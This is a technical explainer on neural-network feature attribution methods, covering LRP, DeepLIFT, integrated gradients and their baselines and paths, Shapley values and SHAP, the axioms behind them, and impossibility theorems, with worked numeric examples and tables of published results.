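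Flipping the most relevant pixels first made the prediction fall sharply, while starting with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero made it fall very slowly. Some of the most relevant pixels were blank. The gap at the top of a 4 counted as evidence for a 4 because a 9 would have a line there, and flipping the most relevant pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. A test that rewards maps only for marking the ink would have counted these blank pixels as errors.

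This result is weaker evidence for LRP than it seems. The experiment used the basic rule on a ReLU network, where relevance equals gradient × input. Flipping a pixel changes it by −2·x_i, so the predicted change in the score, based on the gradient, is −2 times the pixel's relevance. The test therefore measures nearly the same quantity the map already calculates. Bach and colleagues also acknowledge that digits slightly favour their method.

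They judged the maps of photographs by eye. The maps marked a rooster's comb but gave little relevance to a strongly patterned wallpaper behind a lamp, so the maps were not just copies of the image's edges. For a tabby cat, the map also marked the road, which was similar in colour and texture to the cat's fur. Samek and colleagues later used LRP to compare two ImageNet classifiers, and found that GoogLeNet concentrated more on animals' faces than the older CaffeNet did.

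Shrikumar and colleagues also tested DeepLIFT on digits, but they compared several methods. They used each method to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They ranked the pixels by the difference between their attributions for the two classes and erased up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. They then measured how much the network's score for the new digit changed relative to its score for the original, over about a thousand images. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation is not a common problem on these images.

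Their other test used artificial DNA, so they knew which parts of each sequence mattered. They generated sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each of two patterns, the binding sites of the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned to detect GATA1, to detect TAL1, and to detect whether both were present.

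The task that requires both patterns resembles min(x1, x2), since neither pattern is enough alone. For this task, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total contribution of zero or less. Neither DeepLIFT with RevealCancel nor guided backpropagation multiplied by the input made this error, but the latter also credited TAL1 in the task that concerned only GATA1.

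However, using RevealCancel in every layer produced extra noise. The cleanest maps came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues explain that a convolutional unit that stays off has probably detected only a weak, accidental match. This explanation fits the rules' known strengths, but on the digits RevealCancel worked better in every layer, so users can't know in advance which combination will suit a new kind of data.

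## How do integrated gradients reach the same total, and what does the baseline change?

DeepLIFT works unit by unit to divide the change in output, so its attributions can depend on how a network arranges its units. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced integrated gradients, which add up to the same total but use only the gradient of the whole function. To compute them, a program moves the input from the baseline to its actual value in small steps, computes the gradient at each step and averages the gradients.

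### The average slope along a line

Let α run from 0 to 1. The point x′ + α·(x − x′) then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, it is the photograph itself, brightening evenly from black. The attribution of feature i is

a_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the feature's average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature moves.

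To prove completeness, let g(α) be the output at the point x′ + α·(x − x′).

1. By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i′) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the slopes taken at that point.
2. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x′).
3. Integrating the sum in step 1 term by term gives a_i for each feature, so Σ_i a_i = f(x) − f(x′).

In the running example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The ReLU is active until α reaches 0.5, so the gradient is (1, 1) on the first half of the line and (0, 0) on the second half, including at the input. The average gradient is therefore 0.5 for each feature. Each feature moves by 1, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5), which adds up to the required 1.

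DeepLIFT gives the same attributions here. But integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks A and B from the previous section, whereas DeepLIFT's attributions differed between the two.

The missing slope at a ReLU's switching point does not affect the result if the line only crosses such points. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) therefore requires the slopes to exist almost everywhere along the path. A line that runs along a kink breaks this condition. For min(x1, x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two inputs are equal along the whole line, so neither slope exists there. A program that computes the function as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), with a slope of 0 at the switching point, returns (1, 0). Swapping x1 and x2 in the formula gives (0, 1). Both answers add up to 1, so checking the total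 does not reveal the problem.

### How many steps are enough

A program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

a_i ≈ (x_i − x_i′) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + (k/m)·(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m.

In the running example, the result depends on how many of the points have a non-zero gradient.

| Steps | Points with gradient (1, 1) | Attribution of each feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
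| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 19 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value. It recommends checking the total and adding steps if the error is too large. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because its output is highly nonlinear. A map with 300 steps takes about 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

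### Two uses in chemistry

The same paper applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. The input describes each atom and each pair of atoms, and the baseline sets all these features to zero. Because the attributions add up to the score, they can be summed by group. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%, which leaves 57% for the individual atoms.

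In a related network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This was suspicious because an atom's neighbours should affect how the network treats it. The network's design was flawed: it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of pairs, so any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically. The equal attributions, rather than their total, revealed the flaw, and an inspection of the architecture confirmed it.

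### Pixels that match the baseline

The factor x_i − x_i′ is zero for any feature that already has its baseline value, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit. The same happens in gradient × input when black is encoded as zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of black jets for which integrated gradients treats the jets as unimportant and marks artefacts around their outlines.

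Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, point out that with a baseline of any single colour, pixels of that colour get an attribution of 0. They also describe a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, even though that level would be fatal.

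An attribution of zero is right if the baseline value means that the feature is absent, since a missing feature should get no credit. But black can be the colour of an object, such as a blackbird, as well as the absence of light. A low score is also not enough to make an input a good baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that someone could alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions measured from that picture could contain traces of the alteration, so the paper calls for a baseline with no signal. For text, it replaces each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, with a vector of zeros. No real word has this embedding, but training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

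### Black, blurred, random and averaged baselines

The baseline changes both the total and its division. In the running example at (1, 1):

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | (0.233, 0.267) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Average over the first two | 0.25 | (0.367, 0.383) | 0.75 |

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines for images, using the ImageNet classifier Inception V4. Each reflects a different idea of what a missing pixel is.

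| Baseline | How to make it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Give every pixel one colour, such as black | Pixels of that colour get zero |
| Maximum distance | Give every pixel the valid value farthest from its own | Still contains much information about the image |
| Blurred | Smooth the image | Pixels that resemble their neighbours may get little credit |
| Uniform random | Draw every pixel at random | Some pixels match by chance and get almost nothing |
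| Gaussian | Add random noise to the image | The same chance matches |
| Training images | Average the attributions over many real images | Needs more samples for the total to come out right |

Averaging over many random draws removes the chance matches. If the program draws a new baseline and a new α each time, the average is

a_i = E[(x_i − x_i′) · ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α·(x − x′))],

which Erion and colleagues call expected gradients. Real images as baselines avoid blindness to one colour, but the user still has to choose which collection of images stands for missing information.

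To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-rated pixels from 1,000 images and recorded how fast the class score fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that baselines score better when they resemble the test's method of removing pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

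Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, used a different measure, the degree to which a map separates the pixels that people had marked as relevant from the rest (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For ordinary integrated gradients, they found:

| Baseline | ImageNet photographs | Open Images photographs | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
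| Average of black and white | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| Average of two random images | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |

The baselines rank in the opposite order for retina scans and photographs. There were only 165 scans, but the reversal is a good reason not to reuse a baseline from one kind of image on another.

Some fields have baselines with a meaning of their own. In geoscience, as Higgs and colleagues note, a common choice is the average state of the system. Stating the baseline makes clear which difference in output the attribution explains. But in a system with many variables, the average state may never occur.

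### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how easily a baseline can change its meaning. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network to compensate. If a first-layer unit computes w·x + b and every input shifts by m, the new bias is b − w·m. The unit then receives

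w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

exactly as before. The two networks have the same weights, activations and predictions, and the same gradients.

| Method | Map after the shift |
|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Unchanged |
| Gradient × input | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of the lowest pixel value | Unchanged |

A baseline of zeros is a black image in the first network but a white one in the second, where black is −1. In the second network, integrated gradients gives the white strokes zero attribution, because they match the baseline, and credits the black background instead. Gradient × input also changes, because its implicit baseline is zero.

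We can shift the running example in the same way by subtracting 1 from both inputs. The function becomes y = 1 − ReLU(−1 − u1 − u2), and the input (1, 1) becomes (0, 0). A baseline of zeros now equals the input, so the attribution is (0, 0). The shifted baseline, (−1, −1), gives (0.5, 0.5) as before.

Using the lowest pixel value as the baseline worked only because every pixel had shifted by the same amount. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead, the maps made with that baseline changed too. They also based another shift on a drawing of a cat, and the resulting maps showed the cat as the explanation for the prediction of a digit.

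Kindermans and colleagues present these results as evidence that the methods are unreliable, but a more exact conclusion is that the baseline has to shift with the data. If x and x′ both shift by m, their difference and all the gradients along the line stay the same, and so does the attribution, even when m is the checkerboard or the cat. In practice, this matters because many programs rescale images before a network receives them, so a vector of zeros is often grey rather than black. Kindermans and colleagues add that a person would notice a cat in a map of a digit, but might not notice a similar error in a model for sound or text.

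### Noise from the flat part of the path

Even with a sensible baseline, attribution maps of photographs often contain scattered bright pixels. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) traced much of this to the part of the line where the output hardly changes. They split the line where the class score first reaches 90% of its total change, and computed attributions for each part separately on 2,500 ImageNet images.

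| Network | Average α at the split | Size of the later attributions relative to the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 |

The size of the attributions is the sum of their absolute values. The later attributions add up to only a tenth of the change in score, yet they are larger than the earlier ones because positive and negative values cancel in the total. If two features both rise by 1 while their slopes are 5 and −5, the output doesn't change, but the features get attributions of 5 and −5. This cancellation doesn't occur in the flat part of the running example, because every slope there is exactly zero.

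Miglani and colleagues suggest keeping only the earlier part. Its total is 90% of the full change, and its pixel ranking did better on all three networks in a test that removed pixels. The test replaced those pixels with the same zero baseline the attributions used, which may have helped every version compared.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines placed along the line. This is the same as integrating the gradients along the line once, with weights that never decrease towards the input. If the baselines are evenly spread, the weight at each point is α, so each feature in the running example gets 0.125, for a total of 0.25 instead of 1. In a real network, this weighting also makes the flat part of the path count for more.

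### Paths that bend

The proof of completeness works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input. The attribution becomes

a_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(γ(α)) · γ_i′(α) dα,

where γ(α) is the point on the path. Researchers can therefore choose a path that avoids steep, irregular regions without losing the total.

Kapishnikov and colleagues' method, Guided Integrated Gradients, chooses the path as it goes. At each step it finds the pixels with the smallest slopes, such as the lowest 10%, and moves only those towards their final values. Pixels with steep slopes wait, in the hope that their slopes will have fallen by the time they move. A small function shows the effect:

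f = x1 + 4·x2·(1 − x1).

The output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). The straight line attributes −1 to x1 and 2 to x2. The guided path raises x1 first because its slope is 1, compared with 4 for x2. With very small steps, it attributes 0.875 to x1 and 0.125 to x2. Both pairs add up to 1. The straight line's large numbers come from the region where x1 is still low and x2 has a strong effect. They are noise if such inputs never occur, but otherwise they describe the function correctly.

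With a black baseline and Inception, Guided Integrated Gradients raised the score for separating relevant pixels on ImageNet from 0.655 to 0.712, still below Grad-CAM's 0.761. On the retina scans, the score fell from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863, so leaving the path unconstrained can lower the score. The method cannot compute its steps in parallel for a single image, because each step depends on the one before.

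Other researchers have chosen paths for different reasons. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) builds both the path and the baseline from a counterfactual, so that the path leaves the flat region quickly.

Salek and Enguehard look for the path of least resistance, which avoids steep regions as far as possible. They trained a small network to separate two crescents of points. Its output was nearly constant within each crescent, yet the straight line gave some points a large positive attribution for one feature and a large negative one for the other. They propose a further condition to rule this out:

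Σ_i |a_i| = |f(x) − f(x′)|.

This condition is too strict as a general requirement. For f = x1 − x2 at (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), every path gives attributions of (3, −1). Their absolute values add up to 4, but the output changes by only 2. The negative attribution is correct because x2 lowers the output. Salek and Enguehard state that their paths always meet the condition, but no path can meet it for this function. Their method does help with the black jets. A bent path can brighten a black pixel and darken it again, so the pixel can receive a nonzero attribution even though it starts and ends at its baseline value.

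### Paths without a chosen baseline, and causal paths

Some recent methods avoid choosing a baseline image. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) starts from the input and changes it until the network gives every class nearly the same probability, so the reference is a prediction that favours no class. The path still ends at a particular image, and the attributions add up to the difference between the scores for the input and that image. Across six ImageNet networks, the method improved most clearly on one of several measures.

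In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) compute attributions along a path towards the network's decision boundary. These attributions sum only approximately, and to a change in the classification loss rather than in the class score. On a test that reveals the highest-rated pixels first, the method scored higher than the strongest competitor on four of five networks, by up to 15.4%. It did not consistently locate objects better, and Yavari and colleagues advise checking any method tuned on one measure with an independent one.

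*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) changes the path for another reason. In biological data, one gene often controls another, but ordinary integrated gradients credit only the gene that the model uses directly. The causal method uses a graph of which features cause which to send part of each feature's credit back to its causes. Suppose f = x2, where x1 causes x2 and the expected value of x2 is 2·x1. At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), ordinary integrated gradients give (0, 3). The causal version credits x1 with the 2 units of x2 that it explains and x2 with the remaining 1, giving (2, 1). The total is still 3, but the method violates the dummy axiom because x1 gets credit even though the function does not depend on it.

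On artificial data with known causes, the method's ranking of the root causes matched their true effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values came close but took far longer to compute. Both methods were given the true causal formulas, which a user would rarely have. On real measurements of cells exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers immune defences, the method ranked the regulating genes higher than ordinary integrated gradients did. Ordinary integrated gradients were better at finding the genes whose activity had changed most. Michiels and colleagues say their method is not meant for debugging a model, because it describes causes in the data. Removing or reversing connections in the graph made the method's results worse, while adding false ones did little harm.

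## What does the sum leave undecided?

Every path from the baseline to the input gives attributions with the same total, but how that total is divided among the features depends on the path. In the running example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that raises x1 first and then x2 gives attributions of (1, 0). Raising x2 first gives (0, 1), and the straight line gives (0.5, 0.5). All three satisfy completeness, so researchers have looked for further axioms to narrow the choice.

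### Linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry

Linearity requires that if h = a·f + b·g, the attributions for h equal a times those for f plus b times those for g. For example, if a bank averages the scores of two credit models, each input's attribution for the average score must be the average of its attributions for the two models.

The dummy axiom gives zero attribution to a feature that the function does not depend on. Symmetry applies to two features whose values can be swapped without ever changing the output. If they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, they must receive equal attributions. In the running example at (1, 1), symmetry and completeness together allow only (0.5, 0.5). At (1, 3) the output is also 1, but symmetry does not require equal attributions because the two input values differ.

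Completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom allow only one attribution when a function is a sum of terms that each use one feature, f = g1(x1) + g2(x2). Linearity lets us attribute each term separately and add the results. In the first term, the dummy axiom gives x2 zero, so completeness gives x1 the whole change from the baseline, g1(x1) − g1(x1′). Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove this step for any number of features. For the score S = 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 at (1, 10), with a baseline of (0, 0), the only possible attribution is (2, 5). The axioms allow more than one attribution only when features interact, meaning that the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of another.

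With a baseline of zero, every method that satisfies these axioms must return (3.5, −3) for the noise-cancelling model f = x1 − x2 at (3.5, 3), although x2 contains only noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP for giving importance to variables that have no statistical association with the target. The same criticism applies to the plain gradient, so giving up completeness alone would not solve this problem.

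### Friedman's theorem

A path method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom if its path does not depend on the function. In 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claimed the converse, that only path methods satisfy these three axioms and implementation invariance. The paper gave no proof of its own and relied on a cost-sharing theorem that Friedman published in 2004.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, report that Friedman assumed the cost function is smooth, zero demand costs nothing, more demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share is negative. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is a weighted average of path methods with monotone paths. On a monotone path, each feature moves only towards its final value.

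*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives an example of how much freedom this leaves. Take f = x1·x2 and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope of f with respect to x1 is x2, so the attribution of x1 is the area under the path, and that of x2 is the area above it. The two areas fill the unit square, so the attributions sum to 1 whichever path is chosen.

| Path | x1 | x2 |
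|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Along the curve x2 = x1² | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 0 |

### Where the 2017 claims fail

Friedman's assumptions do not hold for neural networks. A class score can fall when a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, which also allows paths that turn back. For f = x1·x2, suppose a path goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), then continues through (1, 0) to (1, 1). It gives −1 to x1 and 2 to x2. These still sum to 1, and the method satisfies all the axioms in the claim. But no average of monotone paths could give x1 a negative attribution here, because raising x1 never lowers the output in the square.

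Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative attribution if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy all the axioms are then averages of monotone path methods. The main step of the proof is to add a linear function steep enough to make the original function non-decreasing, which is possible because a smooth function on a bounded region has bounded slopes. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity allows the linear function's attributions to be subtracted. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths do not run along the kinks. They left open whether, without the extra axiom, every method that satisfies the others is an average of paths of some kind.

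The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas show that this is false too. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features share both a starting value and an ending value. Lerma and Lucas give a formula for a path that is straight in that case and curved otherwise. For x1·x2 at (1, 0.5), with a baseline of (0, 0), their path gives about (0.229, 0.271), while the straight line gives (0.25, 0.25). They admit that the example is artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that their guided path, which bends for a practical reason, also preserves symmetry. However, the path depends on the function's slopes, so the method does not satisfy linearity in general.

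Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the 2017 proof of completeness. The proof assumed only that the function is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give it an attribution of 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas close the gap by also requiring that the function have a limit on its steepness, as common networks do, and a slope at almost every point of the path.

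### What singles out the straight line

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later found several sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. One set relies on affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If every feature differs between the baseline and the input, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. Symmetry then requires all the features to rise together, and changing the units back gives a straight line from the baseline to the input. Lerma and Lucas's curved path violates affine scale invariance because its shape depends on the features' values.

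| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity |

If a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its attribution per unit of change is not greater either, even when the two features belong to different functions. ReLU networks do not have a slope at every point, so they need a version of this condition that does not require one.

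These conditions are reasonable for some uses but not all. The running example depends only on x1 + x2, so at (1, 3) proportionality requires attributions of (0.25, 0.75). This seems fair if the inputs are dollars in a shared investment whose payout cannot exceed 1, but less convincing if they are two pieces of evidence, each sufficient alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that proportionality seems more natural in cost sharing than in machine learning.

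### Shapley values and SHAP

For two pieces of evidence that are each sufficient, an equal split may seem fairer, and Shapley values provide one. Start with every feature at its baseline value, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and credit each with the change in output at its turn. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over all orders:

a_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

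Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S have their actual values, and the sum runs over all sets that leave out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), shows how this differs from integrated gradients. The output is 1.

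| Order | Change from x1 | Change from x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the straight line, the inputs are (α, 3α), so x1 is always the smaller one. The slope is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so integrated gradients gives (1, 0). Both answers are complete. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which uses this example, calls it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

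Which attribution is right depends on the question. (1, 0) correctly shows which input limits the output, because raising x2 above 3 does not change the output. But it is misleading about which inputs are necessary, because the output falls to 0 when x2 does. Even so, (1, 0) does not violate the sensitivity axiom, which only covers a baseline and an input that differ in one feature.

Shapley values satisfy every condition in the first row of the earlier table except that they average over many paths instead of using one. Each order of switching features from baseline to input is a path along the edges of a box, and n features have n! orders. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify considering a single path on the grounds that it takes less computation, but this does not make its division of the total any fairer. Computation is a real obstacle for Shapley values, though, because each extra feature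 doubles the number of feature sets. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients usually needs. The paper also suggests that some mixtures of input and baseline may differ so much from the training data that they cause errors in the attributions.

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, estimates Shapley values and usually replaces the single baseline with an average over data. There are two main ways to fill in the missing features. The marginal version draws their values without regard to the features that are present, while the conditional version draws values that tend to occur with those features. The two can give different attributions when features are correlated. Suppose f = x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data. The marginal version gives all the credit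 to x1. The conditional version splits it equally, since knowing either feature is enough to predict the output. This breaks the dummy axiom, because x2 gets credit even though f doesn't depend on it.

### Interactions

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can agree on an attribution that doesn't show how much the output would change if a feature were removed. For f = x1·x2 at (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 6 and both methods give 3 to each feature. Removing either feature, however, lowers the output by 6, to 0. These two effects add up to 12, so they can't both appear in a complete attribution, whose values must sum to 6.

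Three functions with the same output at (1, 1) make the missing information visible:

| Function | Integrated gradients and Shapley values | Output without x1 | Output without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| x1·x2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

In the first function either feature alone is enough, in the second each adds half, and in the third both are necessary. Symmetry and completeness force the same attribution in all three cases, so another method that satisfies both properties would not distinguish them.

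Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide an interaction differently when the features play different roles in it. For x1²·x2 at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), because x1 appears twice in the product. Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2), because the output is 0 if either feature is missing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use x1¹⁰⁰·x2, where integrated gradients divides the output 100 to 1. They call this division equitable and an equal one naive. Their view is reasonable if repeated multiplication counts as a larger contribution, but it does not follow from completeness.

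Interactions between pixels are common in photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a bicycle remains recognisable if any one pixel is missing, but not necessarily if a whole wheel is. The separate effects of the wheel's pixels therefore don't show how important the wheel is.

### Why one number per feature is too few

Srinivas and Fleuret's theorem, mentioned earlier, sets a more general limit for networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. On each piece the output is w·x + b, with one weight per feature and one constant. They want a saliency map to have two properties:

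- Weak dependence: the map is the same for every input on a piece and depends only on that piece's w and b.
- Completeness, in a broader sense than usual: someone who knows the map and the input can work out the output f(x) by some fixed formula, which need not be a sum. In the version with a baseline, the maps and the two inputs must be enough to work out f(x) − f(x′).

The proof counts parameters. With D features, a linear piece has D weights and one constant, or D + 1 numbers, but the map has only D. If the map changes continuously with the parameters, some different pieces must therefore share the same map. Without continuity, the map could encode two numbers in the digits of one. A fixed formula would give pieces that share a map the same output at every input in the region, although their outputs differ.

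A variant of the running example shows the problem. Compare

min(1, x1 + x2) and min(2, x1 + x2)

at (3, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). For both functions, the gradient is (0, 0) at the input and (1, 1) just above the baseline. But the first output rises by 1 and the second by 2, so nobody could recover the difference from these gradients. The proof has exceptions. A network without biases has no constants to lose, and when the input and baseline lie on the same piece, the constants cancel.

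The remedy is to report more numbers, as Srinivas and Fleuret do by adding the biases' contributions to gradient × input. This gives an exact total without a baseline. They call the input gradients and bias contributions together the full gradient. In a convolutional layer, each filter applies the same bias at every position, so the bias's contributions form a grid that can be displayed as a picture. Their method, FullGrad, takes the absolute values of these grids, rescales them, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them to the map for gradient × input.

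FullGrad combines everything into one number per pixel again, so the theorem applies to it too, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge. It did well in a test on ImageNet photographs, where blacking out the pixels it rated lowest changed the output less than blacking out those rated lowest by four other methods. But a version that kept the signs worked better for erasing pixels to turn one digit into another. The theorem does not apply to the full gradient, but the full gradient is much harder to read than a map and, as the running example showed, can attribute the entire output to a bias.

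### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Many people read a large positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, or at least that the output responds to it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, shows that complete methods can give no information about such local questions. The theorem has four main assumptions:

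- The method is complete, measured from the average output over a collection of baselines.
- It is linear in a limited sense: when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave one way near the input and another way far from it. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
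- Some of the baselines lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP both qualify.

Suppose a rule looks at the attribution and answers whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. Let p be the chance of a correct "yes" on the model where the rule does worst among those for which "yes" is right. Let q be the same for "no". The theorem states that

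p + q ≤ 1.

A coin toss that ignores the model already reaches p + q = 1.

The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere. Three functions of one feature, compared at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, show how:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4x − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

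Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for all three functions, but a small increase in x raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. A rule based only on the attribution must therefore predict an increase with the same probability, r, for all three. It is right with probability r on the first function and 1 − r on the third, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Adding terms for other features doesn't help, because linearity keeps this feature's attribution at 1. Changing the function near the baseline can also produce any other attribution without affecting the slope at the input.

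This worst-case result does not show that attributions are random or that they fail on every trained network, and it may not apply to a class of simpler models. In a linear model, for instance, the contribution and the change in the feature together determine the slope. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and gives the exact effect of a very small change in the input.

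The paper applies the result to two practical tasks: finding features that a model should not rely on, and recourse, or telling someone what to change to get a different decision. It advises stating the question precisely and then testing it by running the model. A loan applicant who wants to know whether an extra £1,000 of income would help can find out by running the model once more with that income. The paper also includes experiments on eight data sets, and concludes that once the task is clear, repeated runs like this can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. This advice works best for specific questions, because a question about every combination of pixels in a photograph would need far too many runs.

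*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses a proof checked in the language Lean to show that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not the requirement that attributions sum to the output. The conflict arises because many models can be equally good. If two features carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and another on the second, so a ranking that suits one model is wrong for the other.

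### How far complete methods can depart from gradient × input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau's theorem, mentioned earlier, states that a method satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom gives gradient × input plus a remainder when the function is smooth. The first part is the attribution of the function's linear approximation at the input. For inputs between 0 and 1, the remainder has a length of at most

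L·d·M / 2,

where d is the number of features, M is the function's greatest curvature, and L limits how much the attribution can change when the function changes slightly. If the curvature is zero, every such method gives the same answer as gradient × input measured from the baseline.

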